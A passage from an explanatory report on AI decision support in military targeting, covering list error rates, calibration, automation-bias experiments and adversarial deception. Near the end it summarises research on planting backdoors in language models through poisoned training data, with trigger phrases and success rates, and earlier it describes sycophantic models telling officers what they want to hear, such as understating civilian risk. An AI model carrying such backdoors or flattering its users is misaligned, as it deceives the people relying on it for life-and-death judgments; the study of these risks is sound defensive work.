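- share of flags that are correct: 18,000 ÷ 67,000 = 27 percent

Nearly three in four people on the list are not combatants. The classifier wrongly flags only a small share of civilians, but civilians outnumber combatants 49 to 1, so those errors make up most of the list. When the share of combatants in the population (the base rate) is low, most of a list can be wrong even if the classifier works as its makers promised.

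The next table shows what happens to the list when staff change the threshold or add a check. All the numbers are again invented.

| What the staff do | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the classifier as it is | 18,000 | 49,000 | 27% |
| Lower the threshold, so that it finds 95% of combatants and wrongly flags 10% of others | 19,000 | 98,000 | 16% |
| Keep the original threshold and remove women, who make up half of the wrong flags | 18,000 | 24,500 | 42% |
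| Keep the original threshold and add an independent check that removes 95% of wrong flags and 5% of correct ones | 17,100 | 2,450 | 87% |

Lowering the threshold adds 50,000 names, of which only 1,000 (2 percent) belong to combatants. A force that lowers the threshold because it has run out of targets is therefore adding the least accurate part of the list. Checking only for sex removes many errors but doesn't protect a man whom the classifier has flagged by mistake. The independent check works very well if it really is independent. If the analyst looks at the same phone records that produced the flag, the same coincidence will probably mislead the analyst too.

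The 10 percent error rate that +972 reported for Lavender measures something different from the 5 percent in this example. The 5 percent is a false-positive rate, the share of non-combatants whom the classifier wrongly flags. The Lavender figure is the share of names on a list that were wrong, which in the invented region is 73 percent. If 10 percent of 37,000 names were wrong, that would be 3,700 people, or about 0.16 percent of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. An official could then truthfully say that the system had wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2 percent of residents, even though one in ten of the people it marked for death was the wrong person.

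The estimate of 3,700 is also shaky. The moving threshold matters more than sampling error, which would be about 3.5 percentage points either way for a random sample of 300 names. An error rate measured at one threshold doesn't apply to a longer list made at a lower one, which would normally contain a higher share of errors. The reviewers were also checking for affiliation with Hamas, and if they defined it as loosely as the training data reportedly did, they would have counted some civilians as correct. The true share of non-combatants was probably above 10 percent, but there is no good way to estimate how far above.

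### When the conditions change

A classifier can also become less accurate even if its parameters don't change. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of a threat-detection tool trained on rural data that becomes inaccurate in a city. Conditions can change within a single war too. As people flee, bridges fall and markets close, movements that used to be normal become rare. SIPRI calls this growing mismatch with the training data "data drift". Ordinary records also go out of date, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the old database behind the Minab school strike.

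A US Air Force test shows that even a small change from the training data can make a system unreliable. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental program that had learned to recognise a single missile in data from a sensor at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program was right only about 25 percent of the time. Defense One describes the target as a surface-to-surface missile, while HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* describes it as surface-to-air.

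People who have seen a truck from the side can recognise it from above because they know it is a solid object, but to an image model the view from above is a new pattern. One remedy is to collect pictures from more angles, which developers of driverless cars do by sending out more cars. An armed force, however, may have vast amounts of overhead video and almost nothing from other viewpoints, according to Fudzilla's account of the same test. It also can't arrange to take thousands of photographs of an enemy's newest launcher in the snow.

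Maven had similar trouble. According to figures published in 2024, it identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time in tests, compared with 84 percent for analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps. Its training data came largely from deserts, and its accuracy reportedly fell below 30 percent in bad conditions such as snow.

Image recognition has improved since both results were published and Maven has changed a great deal, so it would be wrong to apply the 60 percent figure to the war against Iran. But the more recent figures tend to measure output rather than accuracy. GZERO Media (2026) reports, citing the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. Accuracy could have improved, worsened or stayed the same over that period.

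Good results in Iran might not carry over to another war. A Ukrainian weapon maker told Air Force Times that autonomous targeting suits "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged", and the article suggests that this may describe Iran's fixed military sites. Decision support software also has to recognise targets. A large base that hasn't moved in 20 years is about the easiest target for an image model to find, while a mobile launcher under a net in a forest is among the hardest. An army that judged its software by how well it found such bases would learn little about how well it could find hidden launchers.

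More testing would help up to a point, but a test can cover only the conditions that somebody thought to include. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that formal methods and simulations can only partly assess AI systems. It concludes that fielding a system without understanding its behaviour well enough makes compliance with the laws of war impossible. That standard is demanding, since armies have never fully understood how their weapons or soldiers would behave in a new war.

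### How far to trust a confidence score

Low accuracy is less dangerous when the operator knows about it. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of 100 objects that a well-calibrated detector identifies with 90 percent confidence, about 90 should be identified correctly. The program in the Air Force test estimated its success rate at about 90 percent, but the actual rate was about 25 percent. This mismatch worried Simpson more than the low accuracy did. An operator can be careful when a detector gives low confidence scores in unfamiliar conditions, but this one gave high scores.

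A typical image model converts its raw scores into percentages that add up to 100 across the labels it has. If those labels are "launcher", "truck" and "bus", it cannot output "none of these". A water tanker might get 95 percent for "launcher" because it looks even less like the other two.

A detector that is well calibrated on average can also be poorly calibrated where it matters. Suppose it marks 1,000 objects with 90 percent confidence, 900 in open desert and 100 in towns. It identifies 900 of the 1,000 correctly, which matches its confidence score, but those include 846 of the desert objects and only 54 of the 100 in towns, where most of the civilians are.

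A change in the base rate can spoil calibration even when the targets look exactly the same. Suppose a system gives a 90 percent probability that a person is a combatant, or odds of nine to one, and this score is accurate in a region where 2 percent of adults are combatants. If the force moves to a region where the share is 0.2 percent, the odds fall about tenfold, to roughly 0.9 to one. The true probability is then about 47 percent, but the system still displays 90 percent.

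Developers can correct a system's confidence scores if they have recent results to compare them with. If local checks find that only 25 of every 100 objects marked "90 percent" are launchers, the software can display 25 percent instead. Those checks take time and people, and a force needs them most in the first days of a new war, when it has the fewest results.

### Why language models make things up

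Language models sometimes make confident false statements, usually called "hallucinations". The word appears in the title of The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

These models invent details largely because they learn to predict text, and the form of a sentence can be easy to predict when its most important detail is not. After the words "The battalion crossed the river at", military reports nearly always give a time. The model therefore produces a time, perhaps 0430, whether or not it has any information about this battalion. The risk of invention grows when the training text contains little about a subject, so a model that writes fluently about past wars can invent details about a new enemy unit or a front line that moved last week.

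Further training can encourage guessing. Suppose developers award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 20 percent chance of guessing correctly, guessing scores an average of 0.2 points and "I don't know" scores zero, so training makes guessing more likely. If developers also deducted a point for each wrong answer, guessing would score an average of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and "I don't know" would be the better answer.

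Developers can reduce fabrication by giving a model the actual reports and instructing it to answer only from them, but it may still merge two sightings into one or attach a real grid reference to the wrong unit. Calibration is also harder to check, because a paragraph doesn't come with a score for each claim. The model predicts the words "highly likely" the same way it predicts any others, so they may not correspond to any measured frequency.

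Checking can use up much of the time that the software saves. In DASH-2, a US Air Force exercise, AI tools produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* reports that some of the AI plans would not have worked. A plan can be unworkable because it contains invented facts or because it uses true ones poorly, and somebody has to find the fault in either case. If an officer needs five minutes to check each plan, checking ten takes 50 minutes, about three times as long as the human staff took to write theirs.

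Staffs can check a system's output more quickly when they keep to the narrow questions described earlier. Cropsey, an Air Force official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, argues that operators then have "a fairly good intuition" about what the result should look like. But few officers have a reliable sense of whether a stranger's phone records belong to a militant.

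### Human analysts are biased too

Defenders of these systems reply that humans may do worse. B., the officer who described the pressure for more targets, told +972 that he trusted a statistical mechanism far more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. The practice of treating young men as targets came from people, and SIPRI's researchers agree that bias in targeting long predates AI. Even the analysts who outperformed Maven in the 2024 figures were wrong about one time in six.

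A model's bias is also easier to measure than a person's. Developers can run the same model on thousands of pictures from deserts, towns and forests and compare the error rates. They can also change only the home district in one person's file and see whether the score changes. An officer given both versions would remember the first. If developers find a problem, they can add data, remove a proxy variable or raise the threshold, and the correction then reaches every unit that uses the model. SIPRI recommends testing for differences between demographic groups when states review new weapons, although it concludes that nobody can remove bias entirely.

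This argument is strong for tools whose answers people can check, such as launcher detectors. It is weaker for tools that judge whether someone belongs to an armed group, because an army that tests its model against its own intelligence files will miss any errors the model shares with those files.

Bruun and Bo point out that better data also requires more surveillance, because a force must collect more information about the people in a local population to represent them more accurately. Buyers may not know what data a model was trained on, because private companies train many of the underlying models and keep their data secret. Some government representatives told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to its training data, but SIPRI could not tell how many states share this view.

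Lavender was also less cold than B. suggested. People chose whom to label as an operative, and by his own account officers lowered the threshold while their superiors shouted for more targets. Their anger and haste could still affect who died, through a threshold that applied to everyone in Gaza at once. If +972's sources are right, the army also checked a random sample, as advocates of measurement recommend, found that about one name in ten was wrong, and treated the result as permission to stop checking the rest.

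## Do human users catch the system's mistakes?

Suppose a system labels a water tanker as a missile launcher, and an officer must approve or refuse a strike on it. To catch the mistake, she needs information that did not come from the system, such as a patrol's report or video from another angle, as well as the time to examine it and the skill to tell a tanker from a launcher. To stop the strike, she also needs the authority to refuse and superiors who won't punish her for using it. Time and skill won't help her correct the label if it is all she has, and even if she sees the mistake, the strike can go ahead if nobody listens to her.

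Independent information is often the hardest thing for a reviewer to get when checking a recommendation. The evidence attached to the recommendation is usually the same evidence the system used to produce it. A reviewer who studies it may notice that the system misread a picture, but not that a second picture was missing.

Human review comes near the end of the targeting cycle. *Designing Lethal Decisions*, an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, argues that late human overrides are the least reliable way to fix an algorithm's errors, because at that stage the reviewer has little time, incomplete information and often no way to undo the result. An earlier correction, such as removing a wrong entry from a database, also protects every later decision that uses the database.

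### Errors of commission and omission

People make errors of commission when they act on a system's bad advice, as Patriot missile crews did in 2003 when they shot down friendly aircraft that their equipment had misidentified. They make errors of omission when they miss something because the system didn't flag it. For example, an officer might approve a strike because the map shows no protected buildings nearby, although a shelter has opened next to the target and nobody has added it to the database. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing on the screen prompts anyone to look.

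Automation bias can lead to both errors. It is easy to confuse with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief, because either can lead an analyst to approve the system's output. If an analyst already thinks a convoy is hostile, confirmation bias will lead them to accept the label "hostile" and question the label "civilian", while automation bias will lead them to accept either label. Loss of skill is a different problem, in which an analyst may doubt the label but no longer know how to check it.

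Users can also reject good advice, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that identification with their own. If commanders try to reduce automation bias by telling operators that the software is unreliable, the operators may accept fewer bad recommendations but also ignore correct warnings.

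### Experiments with civilians

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how easily a machine could change people's minds. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight grey images for about two-thirds of a second each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer. They then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. They didn't know that the robot's advice was random.

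When the robot disagreed, the 135 people in the university laboratory changed their identification 58 percent of the time. In a second experiment, 423 people online did so 67 percent of the time. The laboratory group's initial identifications were right in 72 percent of trials, and the online group's in 65 percent. Since there were only two possible answers and the robot disagreed at random, it was usually wrong when it disagreed. In those trials, accuracy fell to 54 percent in the laboratory and 41 percent online.

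Making the robot human-like had little effect on how often people deferred to it. They changed their identifications 68 percent of the time with the humanoid and 65 percent of the time with a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box. Participants were somewhat less willing to reverse a decision when they had first seen civilians and deferring meant killing.

Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't closely resemble military targeting. The participants never learned whether they had been right, so they had little chance to discover that the robot's advice was random. They were often unsure of their own memory, and in the online experiment they rated the robot as more capable than themselves. Every adviser was a machine, so the experiments can't separate trust in AI from the weight an uncertain person gives to any second opinion.

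Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which *International Studies Quarterly* published in 2024. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, which could be right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst. Some were told that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", others that testing was still under way. Participants could then change their answer.

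Participants switched their answers more often when the adviser was an AI, especially when they believed it was well tested. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to trust it too much, while those who knew more were better at judging how much to trust it. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

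### Experiments with military personnel

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft test to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's answer against the picture. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimated that when the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it in 8.3 percent of rounds and civilians in 18.2 percent.

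These percentages include rounds in which participants had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no reason to switch. In practice rounds, cadets were right 77 percent of the time and civilians only 52 percent, barely better than guessing. If their first answers in the experiment were about as accurate, cadets abandoned a correct answer roughly 11 percent of the time when the AI contradicted it, and civilians roughly 35 percent.

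Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in AI and decision-making may explain the difference, though they can't prove it. Their analysis gives some reason to doubt this explanation, because being a cadet predicted fewer errors but a participant's score for knowledge of and experience with AI did not. The cadets were also volunteers who received a small amount of course credit, and they took the test three years after the civilians.

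The experiment also appears to overstate algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds. Only about half the rounds had correct advice, so people would have rejected roughly nine out of ten correct suggestions. But the 1,592 civilian rounds in the calculation are close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9 = 1,560). The count therefore seems to include everyone who already had the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues also caution that people may have kept an answer because they were confident in it, rather than because they distrusted the AI.

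*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, offers better evidence of aversion among soldiers from a larger study. It reports two experiments that tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a close replica of a targeting system in military use. According to the abstract, reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, the experiments found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. This is reassuring about blind obedience, but it doesn't show that soldiers catch mistakes, because they could be rejecting good and bad recommendations equally often.

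*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports Lushenko's October 2023 survey of senior American officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer rated nine invented AI systems whose features varied at random, including precision, purpose, autonomy and the number of civilians killed. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for moderately precise ones. Officers also trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more under international regulation. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) appears to report the same survey, so the two don't count as separate evidence.

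These officers clearly cared about quality, but the survey told them how precise each system was. Officers in a new war may not know that, and may use a system they say they distrust if it is the only way to finish the day's work. People's written reasons may also be a poor guide to what they would do. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a study of AI advisers in military ethics, participants often doubted that a machine could understand morality, and none described following it blindly, but people seldom describe themselves that way.

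| Work | Participants | What the researchers measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 558 civilians | Changes of mind after random advice | 58% and 67% reversed when the robot disagreed |
| *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* | 9,000 civilians | Changes of mind after human or AI advice | Overtrust greatest among people who knew a little about AI |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | Switches to a wrong AI answer | 8.3% of cadets' rounds, 18.2% of civilians' |
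| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Responses to a replica targeting system | Aversion, especially when collateral damage was high |
| Lushenko | Senior US officers | Stated trust in invented systems | More trust in precise, non-lethal, regulated systems |

Soldiers seem less deferential than civilians, but the studies differed as much in their tasks as in their participants. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to check the robot against. In the easier aircraft rounds, people could look at the wings and tail, and they deferred less often. This fits the idea that independent information makes people much less likely to defer, though none of these experiments varied that factor alone.

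The aircraft experiments also tested only errors of commission. Participants had no chance to correct their answers without advice, so the results don't show how often a cadet would overlook something the AI had failed to flag.

### What the reviewer never sees

It is hard for a commander to notice that software has left out a plan, just as it is hard to notice a target missing from a list. If planning software generates 40 courses of action and displays the best three, reviewing those three carefully will not reveal that the fourth-ranked plan avoided a crowded bridge. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as moving sensing, targeting and "elements of judgment" deeper into the system, which leaves less of this work for the person at the end.

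Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that systems may combine several analytical steps into one recommendation. Before a strike, analysts may have to establish what an object is, who controls it and whether civilians are nearby. If the screen shows only "recommended target, 92 percent", a reviewer can't tell which of these answers is weak. If it showed each answer separately, with its source and date, the reviewer could challenge one without rejecting them all.

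The wording of a system's output can also affect how users respond to it. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists such framing effects among the basic problems of decision support. A screen could show that a strike has a 90 percent chance of harming no civilians, or a one in ten chance of harming some. The two statements are equivalent, but the second may make an officer pause.

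The experiments may understate automation bias because Holbrook, Kahn and their colleagues asked participants for an answer before showing them the advice. An analyst whose map already has a yellow outline around a vehicle may never form a first answer to defend. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that systems could require users to think before they see a recommendation, or show it only on request. They cite an experiment in which similar measures reduced overtrust, though its participants were planning healthy meals. These measures also take time, and they can't work for a system meant to find objects that nobody has looked for.

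### Language models that agree with their users

A language model can make confirmation bias worse by producing answers that match what users already believe, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. Developers often train models on human ratings, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. This training makes such answers more likely, even when the user is wrong.

A staff officer who favours a strike might ask a model to confirm that the risk to civilians is acceptable. The question already suggests an answer, and the model may emphasise the reports that support it. Its answer would then repeat the officer's own opinion but look like an independent assessment, and her commander might count it as a second source. Rosen and Anderson-Samways worry about a similar case, in which a model understates collateral damage because an accurate estimate would complicate the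 mission.

As with specification gaming, the evidence for this risk comes from experiments rather than a recorded military case. The reliance experiments described above are of little use in assessing it, because people respond differently to a one-word identification than to a page of fluent argument that they can question. Staffs can reduce the risk by asking neutral questions, or by having one officer ask the model for the case for a strike and another ask for the case against. If the model's arguments for both sides are equally confident, its support for either side is weak evidence that that side is right.

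The number of people exposed to this risk is growing. INSS (2026), a publication of an Israeli security research institute, reports that the Pentagon plans to give millions of military personnel and government employees AI tools through its GenAI.mil platform. Most of them will not choose targets, but they will write many of the summaries that commanders read.

### Losing the skill to check

Analysts learn to recognise a disguised launcher by studying hundreds of pictures and finding out when they were wrong. If software does the first search, they get less practice. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that repeated deference may wear down the ability to make complex assessments independently. A force that lost this ability would be poorly prepared if the software failed.

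People may also learn the machine's mistakes. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) reports an experiment in which people classified images with the help of a biased AI and then without it. They kept making the AI's errors when they worked without it, and extended them to ambiguous images. The researchers think participants may have learned a new, incorrect rule from the AI's recommendations. The experiment involved a short classification task, so it can't show how years of using a system like Maven would affect people. But if experienced analysts were affected in the same way, a headquarters could not restore their independent judgment just by switching off the software.

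A more accurate system can make its users worse at catching its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If a system is wrong once in a thousand recommendations, a reviewer who handles 50 a day will see a mistake about once every 20 days. She therefore has good reason to trust the system and gets little practice at spotting its errors.

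### Pressure to approve

The time available for review depends on staffing as well as software. Suppose each target needs one reviewer, and a headquarters handles 340 targets a day, the average rate reported for the American campaign against Iran. Ten reviewers working 12-hour shifts would have about 21 minutes for each target, while two would have about four minutes. If commanders use faster software to justify cutting staff, the reviewers don't get the time it saves.

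*When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, an essay from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that review becomes a formality when people receive recommendations faster than they can question them. The best-known example is the 20-second checks that officers described for Lavender, although Kahn and colleagues believe early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. They attribute the outcomes to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. If they are right, more careful review might have changed little, because the rules would have permitted the same strikes.

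Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about procedures in general. If a unit's standing orders require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, an operator who obeys will approve bad recommendations even without automation bias, and psychological tests of that operator would show no problem.

Junior analysts may also worry about their careers, because reporting that Maven's labels are poor could seem like criticism of the senior officials who have publicly promoted it. Lushenko notes that the norms leaders set shape how subordinates adopt AI, and that people sometimes trust a system because they see others using it. CSET warns that organisations may rely too heavily on software because it seems easy to use, especially in extreme situations when they are willing to take more risk.

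In a unit judged by its output, an officer may have to explain refusing a target more than approving one. If she approves a bad recommendation, she can say that she followed the system, but if she refuses a good recommendation to strike a launcher and it later fires, she can cite only her own judgment. This may counteract the caution that might otherwise be expected of officers, since psychologists have found that people usually blame harmful actions more than harmful inaction.

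### Can a person and a machine do better together?

People would still make mistakes without the system. The crew of the *Vincennes* made a fatal error under stress even though they had a correct answer available, and a tired analyst can overlook a vehicle that an image model would find every time. But people and machines tend to make different mistakes, so the two together could outperform either alone. An image model may confuse a tanker with a launcher because of its outline, while an analyst may know that tankers use that road every morning.

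Whether human users catch the system's mistakes depends on how well they can tell good recommendations from bad ones. The table compares four invented reviewers of a system that makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong. In the last column, each wrong approval counts as five times as bad as a wrong refusal.

| What the reviewer does | Wrong ones approved | Right ones refused | Total errors | Weighted cost |
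|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100 | 0 | 100 | 500 |
| Refuses 10% at random | 90 | 90 | 180 | 540 |
| Refuses 60% of wrong ones and 10% of right ones | 40 | 90 | 130 | 290 |
| Refuses 60% of wrong ones and 5% of right ones | 40 | 45 | 85 | 245 |

A reviewer who refuses recommendations at random looks independent but makes the results worse. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of the system's mistakes but also refuses 10 percent of its good recommendations increases the total number of errors, yet nearly halves the harm if wrongful strikes count for more than missed targets. A force therefore can't tell whether review is working until it has decided how much worse a wrongful strike is than a missed target.

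If 100 of a system's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and accepting a wrong one is as bad as refusing a right one, a reviewer reduces the total number of errors only if she is more than nine times as likely to refuse a wrong recommendation as a right one. If only 10 were wrong, she would have to be more than 99 times as likely. As a system improves, fewer people can correct it usefully from the same evidence, so independent information becomes more important.

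Lushenko cites research finding that human–machine teams did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. This is a good reason to test the pair together, since separate scores for the software and the analyst don't show how often the analyst overrides a correct output or gives up a correct judgment because of the software. A force still has reason to keep the human reviewer, because it may not know beforehand which of the two will be better in a new war, and the best performer on average can still make the worst individual mistake.

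### Explanations, confidence and training

Designers often have the system explain its recommendations to help users review them. In the *Black Box Warfare* experiments, explanations reduced algorithm aversion and, according to the researchers, led users to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. But reducing aversion helps only when the advice is good. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get users to verify an output independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

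A useful explanation gives the reviewer something to check. For example, a reviewer who reads "last photographed 11 days ago" knows to look for a newer picture. An explanation such as "strong match with known launchers" only restates the system's label.

Displayed confidence has a similar weakness. Cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested, while the comparable civilians barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, so the description of the adviser's testing did not predict whether the advice was accurate. Relying on a claim about testing is sensible only if the claim is true. An officer who paid close attention to the confidence score of the overconfident Air Force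 detector described earlier would have done worse than one who ignored it.

The cadets' results and the nine-country survey give some support for training, but the survey also suggests that a short introduction to AI could leave people overconfident. CSET recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass examinations on the system they use, and that units renew their certification regularly. An examination could include convincing but wrong recommendations and screens on which the system has failed to mark something important.

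Units could also insert known mistakes into the ordinary workload during exercises and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport security staff face a similar test when software adds fake images of weapons to their X-ray screens. Commanders would learn how often tired reviewers with a long queue reject bad recommendations and how often they reject good ones, which they can't learn just from knowing that somebody approved every strike.

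## How can an adversary mislead or disable these systems?

An enemy who finds that a certain kind of netting hides missile launchers from an image model will put it over the most important launchers first. Snow can also hide launchers from the model, but it falls on important and unimportant ones alike.

A detector with a given miss rate can be much less useful when the enemy controls which targets it misses. Suppose an enemy has 100 launchers, ten of which carry its longest-range missiles. If the detector has a 10 percent chance of missing each launcher, independently of the others, it will miss one of the long-range launchers on average, and the chance of missing all ten is one in ten billion. If the detector's miss rate is 10 percent because the enemy has ten effective camouflage nets, the enemy can put them over the long-range launchers, and the detector will miss all ten.

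Average test performance is therefore a poor guide to how a system will perform against an opponent who chooses where the errors occur. Opponents also respond to repairs. Snow stays the same after developers add snowy pictures to the training data, but an enemy who notices that the nets have stopped working will try something else.

Puscas sorts deliberate attacks by what they damage. Attacks on confidentiality steal information about a model or its data, attacks on integrity change what the model learns or how it acts, and attacks on availability stop it from working. Stolen information can also make deception easier, since an enemy who knows what a detector looks for can build a better decoy.

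### Decoys and false signals

An enemy can deceive a targeting system without knowing anything about its software. During NATO's 78-day air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999, Yugoslav forces in Kosovo hid their armour and put out dummy tanks, guns and bridges. NATO announced that September that its aircraft had hit 93 tanks. *Newsweek* reported the following May that US Air Force investigators could verify only 14 destroyed tanks. Decoys explain only part of the gap, because the two counts used different standards of proof and the Yugoslav army had time to tow wrecks away.

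The *Washington Post* reported in August 2022 that Ukraine's wooden decoys of American HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The figure came from Ukrainian officials, who had reason to make the decoys sound effective.

People chose the targets in Kosovo, and no public evidence shows that AI chose them in the Ukrainian case. But an image model may be easier to fool than an analyst. A wooden launcher only has to match the visual pattern the model learned, while an analyst may notice that it has left no tracks in the mud. If an enemy sets out four convincing decoys for every launcher, a detector that can't tell them apart will be wrong about four in every five objects it marks as launchers, however well it did in testing.

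Camouflage makes a real target look like something else. In 2023, satellite photographs showed Russian bombers with car tyres laid across their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings make it hard for many image models to recognise an aircraft. A person can still recognise the bombers in the same photographs. It is not publicly known whether the tyres ever saved a bomber from a missile.

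An enemy can also send false signals, which is called spoofing. In June 2021, ship-tracking data showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate sailing up to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. H I Sutton reported for USNI News that webcams showed both ships still in port in Odesa. A decision support system that relied on the tracking data alone would have displayed two NATO warships at the edge of the base.

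### Altered images and the cost of resisting them

Researchers can also alter a picture so that a model misreads it while a person sees no important change. DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's research agency, gives the example of an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's model read as a 45 mph speed limit, although a human driver would still have recognised it as a stop sign.

Such alterations work because an image model adds up evidence from thousands of pixels. If changes to 10,000 pixels each shift a label's score by only 0.001, the total shift is 10, which may be enough to change the label. People don't add up pixels this way, so they can look at the altered picture without seeing why the model got it wrong.

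The stop sign was an example in DARPA's announcement of GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), a programme to develop defences that work against broad classes of attack. Existing defences tended to stop only the attack their designers had in mind, according to DARPA's *GARD* page. DARPA (2021) made the programme's evaluation tools public, including Armory, a virtual testbed where researchers can try a defence against known attacks and then vary the scenario. GARD's researchers also published a toolbox for building defences and a dataset for studying how well physical patches fool object detectors in real scenes. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that DARPA handed defences from the programme to the Pentagon's central AI office in March 2024. The public tools and dataset give other researchers a common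 way to measure defences, but they don't show how well any fielded military system would withstand an attack.

Making a model harder to fool usually makes it worse at its ordinary work. A CSET policy brief on AI and escalation warns that attempts to make AI more robust tend to replace one problem with another. Madry and colleagues (2018) trained one model on ordinary small photographs of animals and vehicles and another on deliberately altered ones. The first model correctly labelled about 95 percent of ordinary photographs but only about 4 percent of altered ones. The second correctly labelled about 87 percent of ordinary photographs and 46 percent of altered ones.

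Which model is better depends on the share of pictures the enemy alters. If that share is *a*, the normal model's accuracy is 95 − 91*a* percent and the hardened model's is 87 − 41*a* percent. They are equally accurate when *a* is 0.16, so the hardened model makes fewer errors only if the enemy alters more than about one picture in six. In most wars the share would probably be far lower. But this calculation counts every error equally, and an enemy would alter the pictures that matter most to it. A force could run both models and send their disagreements to an analyst, but this would take up some of the time the software was supposed to save.

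### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in a model's training data so that the model later behaves wrongly, often only when a particular word or image, called a trigger, appears. Researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor. Ordinary tests miss it unless they happen to include the trigger.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an attacker must control a fixed share of a model's training data to poison it, as most researchers assumed until recently. For a large language model, that share would be an enormous amount of text. In this joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more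 text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each model's data that were meant to teach it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so an attacker who needed the same share of the training text would have had to plant more than 5,000 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text.

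Gibberish is easy to measure in an experiment, but a staff officer would notice it at once. A military attacker would more likely want a subtler effect, such as a model that plays down one unit's movements. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, earlier work found complex behaviours harder to plant. The largest models in use also have far more than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a related experiment with a trigger that switched the model's language, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

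In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted in a model's training data survives later clean training. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the text used to train three small models from scratch, then gave the models several rounds of clean training to turn them into agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer by issuing commands. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run an attacker's command when it encountered a trigger. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 percent of test requests when the trigger was ordinary text that could occur in a user's own request, and on 10.5 percent when it was a rare string planted in material the agent read. The poisoned models performed as well as clean ones on normal work.

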